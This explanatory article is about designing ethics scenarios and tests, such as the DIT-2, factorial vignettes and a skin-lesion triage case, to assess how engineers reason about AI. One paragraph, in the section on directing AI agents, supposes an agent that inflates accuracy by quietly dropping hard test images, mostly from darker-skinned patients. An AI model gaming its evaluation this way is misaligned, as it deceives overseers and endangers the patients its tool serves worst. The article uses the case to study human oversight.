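# Using ethical case studies and scenarios to assess how engineers and designers reason about AI over time

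## What scenario assessments try to measure

In a scenario assessment of ethical reasoning, people read a short description of a situation, usually hypothetical, and say what someone in it should do and why. Researchers call the description a scenario or vignette. The situation is a dilemma if every available action sacrifices something ethically important. A case study is longer, often follows a real event, and includes enough detail for analysis.

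The method comes from moral psychology. In 1958, Lawrence Kohlberg began studying how people reason about invented dilemmas. In the early 1970s, James Rest developed a multiple-choice questionnaire as a quicker alternative to Kohlberg's interviews. Engineering educators later wrote versions with engineering content, mostly to find out whether ethics courses work, and researchers have begun to give scenarios about AI to the people who build it. Some of these researchers test the same people again months or years later to see whether their reasoning has changed.

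### One decision, three reasons

*A Framework for AI-Situated Ethical Reasoning in Engineering Education* (Yung, 2026) describes an AI dilemma of this kind. A team has to decide whether community clinics should start using a smartphone tool that sorts photographs of skin lesions into low-risk and high-risk. The tool is accurate overall, but it misses more of the dangerous lesions on darker skin. Its model is proprietary and only partly explainable, a cloud service stores the patients' images, and clinicians with little access to dermatologists say they may rely on it heavily. But holding the tool back would deny their clinics faster triage.

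Suppose three engineers on the team all vote against release. The first fears blame because her name is on the validation report, and a missed melanoma would damage her reputation with future employers. The second cites the company's release procedure, which requires adequate results in every patient group, and adds that procedures are useless once teams start making exceptions for themselves. The third asks whether a dark-skinned patient who knew the figures could accept an arrangement that speeds up other people's care but makes her own cancer more likely to be missed.

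A tally of votes would record the three engineers' answers as identical, even though their reasons differ. The same reasons can also lead to a different vote. The first engineer's reasoning would favor release if she were offered a bonus for shipping on time, and the third could argue for a limited release because patients with no dermatologist lose most from delay. Kohlberg therefore scored the justification and ignored the verdict. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that he cannot afford and that might save his dying wife. Either answer can receive any score on Kohlberg's scale, depending on the justification.

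Researchers have also asked working developers for both a decision and the reasoning behind it. For *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), researchers held half-hour interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and asked for both in each of three manufacturing scenarios. The opening of each scenario pulled intuitions toward one answer, and later parts raised the stakes to pull them back. If a respondent switched sides partway through, the change suggested which consideration had most influenced their decision.

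Some researchers would include the decision in the score. Yung counts "responsible action" as part of competent reasoning, alongside recognising and weighing the ethical features of a case. On this view, a strong answer to the skin-lesion case would reject unrestricted release but might propose a limited pilot with closer human oversight, more validation on the under-served groups and explicit patient consent. Scoring the decision seems right for engineering, where some decisions are indefensible however well someone argues for them. But experts would have to agree on which decisions those are, and Yung has not yet turned the framework into a test.

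### Rest's four components

Rest broke moral action down into four components. A written scenario reaches some of them much better than others.

| Component | In the skin-lesion case | What a written scenario can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: noticing an ethical problem and whom it affects | Seeing that a good overall accuracy figure can hide missed cancers in one group | A good deal, if the text does not point the problem out |
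| Judgment: working out which action is morally justifiable | Weighing faster triage against unequal error rates | The justification itself, or a choice among justifications |
| Motivation: putting that action ahead of other aims | Preferring a delay to a bonus | Only the priorities people state |
| Implementation: carrying the action through | Telling a manager, and persisting after a refusal | Only plans, or a rehearsal |

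"Ethical reasoning" in these tests means the second of the four components in Rest's model, which is weighing considerations and justifying a choice after recognising the problem. People can be good at this and poor at the other three. *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024), which applies the model to scientists, cites a finding by You and Bebeau that students' competence in one component did not correlate with their competence in another. Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, concludes that a professional lapse can come from a deficiency in any one of the four. Even someone with a fully formed professional identity will occasionally miss a problem, or see it and handle it badly.

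Most dilemma tests point out the ethical problem to the respondent. Once the scenario states that the tool performs worse on darker skin, the respondent no longer has to notice the problem, which is the hard part of the first component. *The Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering* raises this concern. The researchers had been using the Defining Issues Test (DIT-2), the revised version of Rest's questionnaire, along with their own engineering test modeled on it, and they came to suspect that both measured the wrong thing. Ethics teaching might mainly improve people's ability to notice a problem and leave their judgment about it largely unchanged. Bebeau, in *The defining issues test and the four component model*, made a similar complaint that most research on professional education measured only judgment.

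The last two components are even harder to measure. Davis, in *Instructional Assessment in the Classroom*, argues that a teacher can assess sensitivity, knowledge and judgment but not commitment, meaning how often students go on to behave as engineers should. The best available tool is a survey in which students report on their own conduct or that of people around them, and Davis sees no evidence that such surveys reveal much about actual conduct. The conduct that matters also comes after graduation, when the teacher can't observe it. Davis thinks ethics should not have to meet a higher standard than first-year chemistry, where a good mark does not show that an engineer will ever use chemistry at work.

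In *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, Pappas and Berne taught a required engineering ethics course to 84 students in three sections and measured four things before and after: confidence in speaking up, perceived usefulness of the material, intention to act, and performance in a scenario. All four rose. Pappas and Berne treat these as indicators close to action, not as evidence of behaviour at work. Their caution fits the reviews they cite, in which moral judgment explained only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance in observed behaviour.

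### Kohlberg's levels and Rest's schemas

To score reasons, a tester needs a way to rank them. Kohlberg proposed six stages, grouped in three levels. At the preconventional level, people reason from self-interest, such as avoiding punishment. At the conventional level, they appeal to the expectations of others, to rules and to social order. At the postconventional level, they reason from principles that could be justified to everyone affected. The three engineers who voted against the skin-lesion tool roughly represent the three levels, one each.

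Kohlberg thought people moved through stages of moral development one at a time, without going back. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) instead describes a person as having several ways of thinking available at once, with development changing how often the person uses each one. Tests in Rest's tradition therefore estimate how much weight a person gives to each kind of consideration, rather than assigning the person to a stage, and scores can rise or fall by small amounts.

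Rest's group also replaced the levels with three schemas, which are general structures in long-term memory that people use to interpret new situations. Someone using the Personal Interest schema considers what the actor, and the people the actor cares about, stand to gain or lose. Someone using the Maintaining Norms schema considers law, established practice and the duties of a role, and needs no further argument once the rule is clear. In the Postconventional schema, obligations rest on ideals that people can share, that bind everyone reciprocally, and that remain open to scrutiny.

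The schemas differ from Kohlberg's levels in where they place loyalty to family and friends. Kohlberg put it at the conventional level, as part of his Stage 3. Rest's group moved it down into Personal Interest because people's responses to items about loyalty and items about self-interest cluster together. Kohlberg would therefore classify an engineer who would withhold the tool to shield a close friend from blame as a conventional reasoner, while Rest would place that engineer's reasoning under Personal Interest.

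The top end, by contrast, became more lenient. Kohlberg had tied his highest stage to the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, count most modern moral philosophies as postconventional, so a utilitarian and a defender of individual rights can both score high while disagreeing about the skin-lesion tool. They also concede that schemas this general may not settle a particular professional problem. For such problems, people use what Rest and colleagues call intermediate concepts, such as informed consent or confidentiality, which professional ethics courses often teach. A student could learn a lot about informed consent in medical AI and still rank the general considerations the same way as before.

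### Reliability, validity and the size of a change

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A test is reliable in this sense if a class takes it twice in two weeks, with no teaching in between, and the students rank in nearly the same order both times. Testers express this as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. Another common measure, Cronbach's alpha, shows how consistent the parts of a single test are with one another. For the original Defining Issues Test, Rest and colleagues put alpha in the upper 0.70s to low 0.80s, with test-retest reliability about the same.

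Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Students who have learned which phrases their instructor likes may produce very reliable scores that support no conclusion about their reasoning. No single figure can establish validity, so testers gather several kinds of evidence. Rest's group asked, among other things, whether scores rise with education (which accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variance in large mixed samples), rise over time in the same people, and correlate with professional decision making.

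One of their criteria shows how contestable such evidence can be. Scores on the Defining Issues Test typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65, and postconventional thinkers tend to be more liberal. Critics such as Emler and colleagues had argued that Kohlberg's scheme presented political ideology as moral development, and such critics could cite these correlations as support. Rest's group counted them in the test's favour, because a test of how people think about law and authority ought to predict their politics. Their better argument is that the scores still predict the other criteria after controlling for political attitude and verbal ability. This answers the charge that the test measures only politics, but it doesn't show that postconventional reasoning is ethically better, a philosophical claim Rest's group took from Kohlberg.

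A paired before-and-after comparison tests the same people twice and measures how much each person's score changed. If one student goes from 30 to 38 and another from 60 to 64, their gains are 8 and 4, and the average gain is 6. The 30-point difference between their starting scores does not enter the calculation.

Whether 6 points is a lot depends on the scale. Cohen's *d* removes the scale by dividing the average change by a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their mean:

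$$d = \frac{\text{mean after} - \text{mean before}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A class that moves from 40 to 44 on a test with a standard deviation of 16 has a *d* of 0.25. Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, that standard deviation is about 10, and the same four-point gain has a *d* of 0.40. Readers comparing two studies need to know which divisor was used in each.

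Rest and colleagues report a *d* of 0.80 between the first and final years of liberal arts college, and 0.41 for courses built on discussing dilemmas, against 0.09 for comparison groups. Newer work on technology design can report much larger gains. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people took part in group ethics discussions with role-playing AI agents, and their awareness of ethical issues rose by 1.43 and their reasoning about consequences by 1.28. Part of the gap probably comes from a trade-off Davis describes, so it is not good evidence that the agents teach three times as well as a course. More general tests are more likely to register "nothing learned", while tests closer to what a particular group has just practised detect more learning but make it harder to compare that group with others.

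### Who wants the scores

Accreditation creates a steady demand for ethics assessment. ABET, the US-based body that accredits engineering and computing programmes, requires engineering graduates to have seven abilities. The fourth, Student Outcome 4 in *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), is "an ability to recognize ethical and professional responsibilities in engineering situations" and to "make informed judgments" that take account of global, economic, environmental and societal effects. In Rest's terms, this outcome covers sensitivity and judgment but not motivation or implementation. ABET prescribes no particular test, but a programme must have a documented process for assessing how far its students attain the outcome, and must use the results to improve. It may assess a sample of students.

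AI does not appear in the wording of Student Outcome 4. But according to CSAB, a lead society for computing programmes, ABET's computing commission proposed in July 2026 to add the responsible use of AI to the required curriculum and to define the phrase "professional responsibilities". Final action is due in the fall of 2027.

Teachers want to know whether a particular course worked. Many use course evaluations, but Davis points out that these show whether students noticed the ethics and liked it, not what they learned. To measure learning, a teacher can test students at the end of the course against a fixed standard, or test them before and after and look for improvement. Few can check a test's quality before using it. According to Davis, most call a test reliable if the marks fall in the usual range and valid if it sorts students much as they had already sorted them, so a test that reveals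 something unexpected may look like a bad one. Published instruments would help, but Kim and Bairaktarova (2023), in *Assessment Instruments for Engineering Ethics Education*, searched three journals and the main conference series and found only eight for engineering, several of them concerned with attitudes. Yung adds that neither the DIT-2 nor its two best-known engineering relatives, the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT) and the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument (EERI), has any AI content.

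Researchers who study developers usually want to describe which values people in the industry appeal to and what they give up under pressure. They can learn this from eleven interviews without grading anyone. Companies have a different interest, since many already run annual ethics training and could use scenarios to see whether it changes how staff reason. Pappas and Berne remark that such modules coexist with systemic harm, so a better score after training would be weak evidence that the products had improved.

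Nearly all of these purposes concern groups, and a test precise enough to assess a group may be too imprecise to assess one person, because chance errors in individual scores largely cancel out when a hundred students' scores are averaged. Kim and Bairaktarova class most of the engineering instruments as "individual-level", but they mean that the items measure qualities of individual students, which does not justify using the scores to pass or fail one of them. In the EERI, the estimated reliability of the ratings ran from 0.72 to 0.85 for five of the six scored scenarios and was 0.565 for the other. A programme can tolerate one weak scenario in six when it compares this year's class with last year's, but a manager who relied on that scenario to tell an engineer that her reasoning had declined might be reporting only chance error.

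## How to write a scenario that works as a test

Scoring cannot fix a badly written scenario. The writer has to decide whether to use real events, what role to give the respondent, how much technical detail to include, how people will answer, and whether they will make one decision or several. Most published advice on these choices is for teachers, who want a good discussion. For a test, people must be able to answer the scenario alone in a few minutes and must all understand it the same way. It must also still work a year later, when they see it or a similar one again.

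### Real events and invented ones

Martin, Conlon and Bowe (2021) interviewed 16 instructors on Irish engineering programmes for *Using case studies in engineering ethics education*. Fifteen taught ethics through cases. All of them used hypothetical cases, and ten also used real ones, most often the Challenger disaster and the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during official tests. Real events come with court records and news reports, and students cannot dismiss them as far-fetched.

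A famous case is less useful as a test because respondents know how it ended. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although engineers had warned about the cold, and it broke apart, killing seven people. One of the Irish instructors used the case to discuss whistleblowing and found that "everybody said 'I would not have done it'", apparently meaning that they would not have gone along. The students already knew about the explosion, while the engineers had to judge the risk from a worrying pattern in incomplete data. Retesting makes this problem worse because anyone who reads about the case between the two tests has more hindsight the second time.

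A scenario based on a case with a famous ending can also place the ethical problem too late. In *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, Lynch and Kline draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's analysis of Challenger to argue that future engineers should learn to see how risk builds up during routine work. A scenario set on the eve of the launch leaves out that buildup.

Writers can disguise a real case by changing the product and the names. Some respondents will still recognise it, so it helps to ask at the end whether the story reminded them of anything. Writers can also start from little-known real events. *Integrating Real-World Ethical Dilemmas into Engineering Education* (Agha, Atadero and Hedayati Mehdiabadi, 2026) describes ten cases written from 13 interviews with early-career engineers and 184 survey responses. One case came from a single sentence by an engineer whose employer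 wanted a 30-day project finished in under two weeks.

A fully invented scenario gives the writer the most control, because they can change any detail and keep the rest the same. But respondents may find it implausible, and their choice has no consequences for them. *Presentation Format Differences in Factorial Surveys* notes that methodological studies have found systematic differences between people's responses to vignettes and real-life measures.

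### The respondent's role

A scenario can ask about "you", a named stranger, or a member of a team. In *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2025) gave students eight short scenarios about Alice, who uses AI tools in a beginners' programming course, and asked whether she had acted unethically. People have less reason to flatter a stranger than themselves, so a question about Alice may get a franker answer. But a student's judgement of Alice doesn't show what the student would do in her place. A researcher who wants to know people's intentions has to ask about "you" and accept that some answers will be self-flattering.

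The role also determines how much power the respondent has. A junior tester can object, keep records and go to a more senior manager, but she cannot cancel a product. If the scenario leaves out her rank, some respondents will assume they can cancel the product and others will assume they have no say, so their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to ethics.

Critics of engineering cases have long complained that too many are about one engineer facing one choice. Fourteen of the instructors Martin and colleagues interviewed described such cases, while only four described cases about the profession's collective responsibility or society's decisions about technology. Agha and colleagues repeat the criticism that narrow cases mislead students about how freely an individual engineer can decide. One Irish instructor avoided this problem with a case about a robot that malfunctions and kills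 someone. Each student in a group took a different role, and the group had to agree on who was responsible.

Eight of the instructors said they would prefer immersive cases, which put students in a real or realistic setting, with actual data and sometimes outside partners, and leave them to find the problems themselves. One already had students study wastewater treatment using the published environmental assessment for a Dublin drainage scheme. These preferences do not show that immersive cases improve students' reasoning. In *Engineering Students as Co-creators in an Ethics of Technology Course*, Bombaerts, Doulougeri and colleagues (2021) compared a detached approach using real-life cases with one in which students and stakeholders helped create the case. They call research on the effectiveness of such cases underdeveloped.

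An immersive case makes a poor repeated test, even if it works well in class, because it can take weeks, its live data change, and its outside partner may be more forthcoming one year than the next. A short scenario can still have some of the same realism if it includes a colleague who disagrees, a manager with a budget, and a decision that the respondent can influence but not make alone.

### Technical detail

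Detail makes a scenario believable and gives people something to reason with, but it also makes the scenario partly a test of technical knowledge. For example, if the skin-lesion case reports that the tool has lower "sensitivity" on darker skin, a student who doesn't know that sensitivity means the share of dangerous lesions the tool catches may miss the unfairness. If she learns the term in a statistics course before retaking the test, her score may rise even though her ethical reasoning hasn't changed. Adding a one-clause definition to the scenario removes this problem.

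Respondents may also ignore parts of a long scenario. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig's *Komplexität von Vignetten, Lerneffekte und Plausibilität* found that when vignettes were complex or implausible, people based their judgments on fewer of the features described, but their judgments stayed just as consistent. Consistent answers therefore don't show that a respondent considered the whole scenario.

### Fixed options, open answers and sequences

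Existing tests differ on these questions. *Záverečná výskumná správa o modelovaní morálnej citlivosti tvorcov systémov AI* is a 2026 Slovak report on the moral sensitivity of people who build AI, written by the research institute KInIT for the SensAI project. KInIT examined 29 instruments from engineering, health care, business and other fields. Of these, 23 used vignettes, 13 used rating scales, 11 used interviews or similar qualitative elements, and five used explicit rating or ranking of arguments.

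Fixed options are quick to score, and every respondent reacts to the same material. But they also give respondents ideas. An engineer who would never have thought about patients' consent to photographs can still tick it as important when it appears on a list. An open question shows what people think of unaided, but someone has to read and grade the answers, and a tired or hurried respondent may write much less than she could.

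KInIT proposes a test in which respondents read a scenario about AI development, identify the ethically relevant features and the people affected, rate and rank those features, and then explain their thinking in a discussion or interview. The open question, which asks respondents to identify the features and people, comes before the ranking because a list shown at the start would give away the answers.

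For fixed answers, a plain rating scale seems safer than asking people to choose their own number. In an experiment with 408 university students, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, found more missing values and other measurement problems when the scale was open-ended. It made no difference whether the vignettes appeared as running text or as tables.

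A scenario with a single decision makes it easy to compare answers across people and years, while a sequence of decisions can show what it takes to change someone's mind, as in the manufacturing scenarios of *From Values to Frameworks*. Teachers also like sequences. Sara Kim and colleagues reviewed over 100 studies and, according to the Online Ethics Center's summary, list gradual disclosure and distracting details among the things that make a teaching case realistic. The British EPC (Engineering Professors' Council) writes its ethics cases in parts so that teachers can use as much as they need.

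When a test scenario unfolds in parts, later answers depend on earlier ones. Someone who refused to release a product in part one has to accept in part two that the company released it anyway, and may spend the rest of the test defending her first answer. If she takes the test again, she also knows what is coming. A sensible compromise is to record the first decision before revealing more, prevent respondents from changing it, and compare only that decision across respondents.

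### Finding a dilemma that divides informed people

If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a scenario can tell a researcher very little. Suppose 95 of 100 students already say that they would report a fault before taking an ethics course. At most five can move towards reporting it, however good the course is. For a yes-or-no answer, the variance is

$$p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share answering yes. It comes to 0.25 when people split evenly and 0.0475 when they split 95 to 5.

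Tests that score people's reasons and ignore their verdicts also need scenarios that people disagree about. One of the Irish instructors said that if the answer is obvious, "it's not really an ethical question". When one answer is plainly the respectable one, people tend to give the respectable reason that goes with it, and the scenario can no longer be used to tell someone who cares about patients from someone who has learned what to say.

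Agha and colleagues' deadline case shows how a good teaching case can fail this requirement. The text explains that a chemical engineer who rushes the work could cause explosions, toxic releases and deaths, and the teachers' guide adds that safety is non-negotiable. That suits a class learning to resist pressure, but hardly anyone taking a test would argue for rushing. To turn the case into a dilemma, a writer could make the likely harm smaller or less certain and have the delay harm people too, for example by leaving a town without clean water for another month.

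The people who disagree also have to be informed. If half of a group misreads the error rates, their split comes from the misreading. To check for this, the writer can pilot the scenario with perhaps ten people from the intended population. They think aloud as they read, and the writer notes what they believe the facts are, which conflict they see and what they assume where the text is silent. After revising, the writer can give the scenario to a few dozen more people, including some experienced engineers. If four in five or more choose the same option, that option probably needs a more serious drawback. If experts agree with one another while novices split, the scenario is measuring expertise, which may be useful but is a different thing. If most people avoid the choice by inventing a third option, the writer has to rule that option out or give it a drawback.

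### Factorial vignettes

A factorial vignette comes in several versions that differ only in features the researcher deliberately varies. The researcher assigns the versions to readers at random, and can therefore attribute differences in the average answers to those features. In real workplaces, the features tend to occur together. Dangerous projects, for instance, may also have the tightest deadlines and the most insistent managers.

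In one possible scenario, an update to the software that directs warehouse robots has failed one of its checks, and the respondent can release it today or hold it for a week. The researcher varies the severity of the possible harm (late parcels or an injured worker), the deadline pressure (none or a customer launch tomorrow) and the manager's instructions (none or an order to release). Because each of the three factors has two levels, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the scenario.

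| Version | Possible harm | Deadline | Manager's order | Average willingness to release (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late parcels | No | No | 5 |
| 2 | Late parcels | No | Yes | 6 |
| 3 | Late parcels | Yes | No | 6 |
| 4 | Late parcels | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| 5 | Injury | No | No | 1 |
| 6 | Injury | No | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | Injury | Yes | No | 2 |
| 8 | Injury | Yes | Yes | 5 |

To find the weight of a feature, the researcher averages willingness across the four versions that have it and subtracts the average for the four that don't. The risk of injury lowers average willingness from 6 to 2.5, an effect of −3.5. The deadline and the manager's order each raise it from 3.5 to 5, an effect of +1.5.

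In the injury versions, a deadline alone or an order alone adds one point, but the two together add four. This effect, which statisticians call an interaction, cannot be seen in the averages. It would mean that people resist either pressure fairly well but give way under both together, which a single scenario could not have revealed. A researcher who gave the same eight versions again two years later could check whether the manager's order still influenced people as much.

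Each factor a researcher varies multiplies the number of versions of a scenario. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, asked Austrians what invented employees ought to earn. They varied gender at two levels and education, experience, industry and parental leave at three levels each, which makes 162 vignettes. Each respondent judged nine, either all about men or all about women, so nobody could guess that the study was about gender and adjust their answers to seem fair. An ethics researcher could use the same method to hide that a study is about the effect of a manager's order, or of the race of the people harmed.

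*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), a study of AI use at work, has a similar design, in which each participant saw eight of 32 AI vignettes. The researchers used icons and highlighting to draw attention to the features that changed between vignettes. That helps measure how much each feature counts, but it would spoil a test of whether people notice an ethical problem by themselves.

The effects of the features also have to be separable, which can be hard, as the Alice scenarios show. Harrington and colleagues varied how much AI-generated code Alice submitted, how well she understood it, and when in her work she used the tool. Answers from 262 students in Canada and 48 in South Korea depended most on the amount of code, and the Canadian students judged Alice more harshly overall. Three features at three levels make 27 combinations, but the researchers used eight to keep the survey short. Alice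 used the tool early in both scenarios where her understanding was low, and her understanding was high in both scenarios where she used it late, so the effects of understanding and timing are hard to tell apart. In two of the scenarios Alice does almost the same thing: she reads the AI's code, closes the window and writes her own. The researchers classed her understanding as low in one and high in the other, but students could respond to that difference only if they could see it in the text.

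Factorial vignettes measure how much each factor affects people's judgments, but not why. They can show that a manager's order shifted people's ratings by 1.5 points, but not whether people feared the manager, trusted her or thought she was now responsible. Steiner and colleagues caution that the weights also depend on the particular levels chosen for each factor. An order from a chief executive, for example, might have a larger effect.

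### What AI work adds

Researchers at KInIT, in Slovakia, argue that older tests are poorly suited to AI work. The Moral Competence Test, one of those they examined, includes a story about a doctor whose dying patient asks for help to die. The story has one decision-maker, one patient in front of him and an immediate result. The researchers name five features of AI practice that a scenario should reflect.

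Developers, data scientists, product managers and others share responsibility, and it may be unclear who is responsible for what. For this reason, KInIT would exclude scenarios with a single obvious decision-maker. Ethical questions are also hidden in technical choices, such as which data to collect or which measure of success to optimise. In earlier work on smart electricity meters, developers first described their worries as being about security and privacy, and raised deeper moral concerns only in workshops with ethicists. The people who build a system rarely see those it harms, and the harm may come much later. Legitimate values conflict, as when making a system fairer makes it less accurate or openness puts privacy at risk, and more than one solution may be defensible. Finally, deadlines, hierarchy, clients and regulators affect what people in an organisation can do.

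None of these is unique to AI, since a bridge also has many designers and a budget. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, and concluded that the ethical issues in AI work largely mirror those in software engineering generally. The practitioners lacked practical guidance for handling them. The sample is small, but the conclusion is plausible, and it suggests that an AI scenario needs new technical circumstances more than new values.

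KInIT's list is also in tension with the finding that people use fewer features when a vignette is complex. A scenario with five departments, an obscure data choice, a harm ten years away, three conflicting values and an impatient regulator would be realistic but nearly useless as a test. A set of four or five scenarios can cover all the features, with two or three prominent in each. KInIT recommends starting with the EERI, because it already uses technical projects and team dynamics, but rewriting its scenarios. It also warns against taking single items from existing tests, since the parts of each test depend on one another.

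### Dilemmas for people who direct AI agents

Many scenarios about software assume that the respondent writes the code. For example, a manager asks her to switch off a safety check, and she must decide whether to comply. But engineers at the leading AI companies now spend much of their time directing and reviewing AI agents, which write most of the code. The students judging Alice in 2024 cared most about how much of the code came from AI, but that question has little ethical content for these engineers.

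When an agent does the work, the engineer still faces a conflict between a deadline and someone's safety, but she has different decisions to make. In one such scenario, an agent working overnight on the skin-lesion tool has raised its measured accuracy by removing blurred photographs from the test set, many of which came from darker-skinned patients. The change is one of sixty awaiting approval, and it has passed all the automatic checks. The engineer did not write it or ask for it. She must decide how closely to look, whether to delay a release to look properly, and how much freedom to give the agent next time. Almost everyone would quickly say "no" if asked only whether they would remove the photographs themselves, so that question would not test how they handle these harder decisions.

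In a study that tests the same people over several years, working methods may change between tests, and respondents may then answer differently because the scenario seems dated. Updating the text fixes this but makes the scores harder to compare. Decisions about releasing a product, disclosing a weakness or supervising a system are safer choices for a long study because they will probably age better than decisions about typing a particular line of code.

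### A complete scenario

Yung built the skin-lesion case to illustrate a framework called AI-Situated Ethical Reasoning. The framework has three parts, in which people must explain why a technical detail matters ethically (recognition), how the evidence bears on competing principles (evaluation), and who should act and why (responsible action). People may move back and forth among the three as new evidence turns up.

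Yung's framework has not been validated as a test. He has not yet put it through expert review, used it in a class or collected students' responses, and he leaves open whether its three parts can be told apart in practice. The scenario below turns his example into a test item, with invented figures and an invented team meeting, and would need the same checks.

> You test software at a company that makes a smartphone tool for community clinics. The tool sorts photographs of skin lesions into low-risk and high-risk, so staff know whom to refer first. Twelve clinics want to start using it on Monday. Their patients now wait four months to see a dermatologist. In your tests, the tool caught 93 of every 100 dangerous lesions on lighter skin and 79 of every 100 on darker skin. Another company owns the model and can explain only some of its results. A cloud service would store the photographs. Clinic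 staff expect to rely heavily on the tool. Your team decides this afternoon. The product manager wants to start in all twelve clinics and improve the tool as results come in. The clinical adviser wants to wait six months for more tests on darker skin. The others are undecided and will ask what you think.

Respondents then answer four questions in order. What matters most in this decision, and to whom? Should the team start on Monday or wait, and why? What else would you want to know, and how could it change your answer? What would you do if the team chose the other course?

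The decision has only two options. Yung's limited pilot is sensible advice, but most people would probably choose it, which would make the test less useful. Someone who proposes a pilot anyway should have to say which clinics go without the tool.

The most important fact missing from the case is how many dangerous lesions on darker skin the clinics catch now. If staff catch 60 in 100, the tool would help even the patients it serves worst, but relying on it would harm those patients if staff already catch 90. The case also omits how many lesions the tests included. If the 79 percent came from 22 of 28 lesions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. Also missing are what patients would be told about the storage of their photographs and whether clinics would see the separate results for darker skin. Yung lists selective reporting among the familiar engineering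 problems that the case can bring out.

The scenario mentions stakeholders such as patients with darker skin, patients with lighter skin, clinic staff and the two companies. It leaves out others, such as patients who drop down the dermatologist's list because the tool has wrongly marked someone else as high-risk. KInIT recommends paying special attention to whether respondents think of people the scenario never mentions.

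For a retest, a parallel version keeps the conflict and changes the story.

| Element | First version | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Phone tool that sorts photographs of skin lesions | Wristband that flags dangerous drops in blood oxygen |
| Who wants it | Twelve community clinics | Twelve home-nursing teams |
| Cost of waiting | Patients wait four months for a dermatologist | Patients see a nurse once a month |
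| Unequal performance | Catches 93 in 100 on lighter skin, 79 on darker | Catches 92 in 100 on lighter skin, 78 on darker |
| Model and data | Another company's model; photographs in the cloud | Another company's model; health readings in the cloud |
| Choice | Start on Monday or wait six months | Start on Monday or wait six months |
| Key missing fact | What clinics catch without the tool | What nurses catch without the wristband |

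Both versions concern skin colour. Using age in the second would make the first harder to remember, but it might also change the moral problem, because many people judge a racial gap more severely than an age gap. If both versions keep skin colour, though, a student may recognise the pattern from a lecture and repeat what they heard, because Yung's example resembles Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's well-known finding that commercial gender classifiers performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others.

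Two versions of a scenario can have similar wording but differ in difficulty. A researcher can check by giving each version to a random half of a pilot group. If 50 percent want to start on Monday in one version and 75 percent in the other, the versions are not parallel. A class that took them a year apart could then appear to have changed its mind even though only the product in the scenario had changed.

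## Tests that ask people to rate and rank considerations

In the Defining Issues Test and the two engineering tests modelled on it, respondents read a dilemma and judge the importance of a dozen ready-made considerations. Their score depends on which ones they pick, so nobody has to grade essays. The two common scoring methods are called P and N2, and two people who reason equally well according to one can get different scores on the other.

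### A dilemma from the DIT-2

*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) prints one of the test's five dilemmas in full. A village in northern India is starving. Mustaq Singh's family has almost nothing to eat, and a rich man nearby is hoarding food to sell when the price goes up. Mustaq thinks about taking a small amount from the warehouse that probably nobody would miss. Respondents rate how strongly they favour or disfavour taking the food on a seven-point scale, but this rating does not count toward the P or N2 score.

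Respondents then rate the importance of twelve questions that someone thinking about the case might ask, from "great" to "no" importance. The questions include whether people should uphold the community's laws, whether any loving father would steal for his family, whether Mustaq is brave enough to risk getting caught, whether the theft would do more good for everybody concerned, and whether he knows a good recipe for tree-bark soup. Finally, respondents pick the four most important questions and rank them.

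The other dilemmas concern a reporter with a damaging story about a political candidate, a school board chair who may have to cancel a dangerous public meeting, a doctor considering whether to give a frail patient an overdose of painkiller, and students demonstrating against US foreign policy. Engineers who take the DIT-2 therefore answer as citizens, without being able to draw on their training.

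### Why the items are fragments

One question about Mustaq is "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" It doesn't argue for or against stealing. People who are used to judging rules from the standpoint of everyone who lives under them can fill in the reasoning and will probably rate the question highly, while others may find it vague and move on. If the question were a full paragraph of argument, respondents could agree with reasoning they would never have reached themselves.

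Rest's group thought that having people rate and rank considerations worked better than asking them to explain themselves, as Kohlberg did, because people often know more than they can put into words. A three-year-old, for example, speaks grammatically without being able to state any rules of grammar. Explanations may also echo whatever theories are current at the time. Rest and colleagues point out that the people Kohlberg interviewed sounded like John Rawls, those the psychologist Carol Gilligan interviewed sounded like feminists, and those in a third project said they didn't deliberate about moral actions.

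Narvaez and Bock (2002) recount that some critics had the opposite worry, doubting from the start that a test could measure moral judgment if respondents never had to answer in their own words. One check is whether people who pick the sophisticated items also understand sophisticated arguments. In *Alchemy and Beyond*, Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) describe a separate test in which people read a moral argument and chose the sentence that best summed it up. Scores on this test correlated with P at 0.67 among 140 people ranging from junior high school to graduate school, but at only 0.34 among 96 adults in their mid to late twenties. An engineering class is more like the second group, since its members are similar in age and education.

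So the items seem to measure understanding, although less precisely among people with similar backgrounds. But they make the task easier than real work, because an engineer who recognises a good question on a list of twelve might never have raised it in a release meeting.

### Catching careless answers

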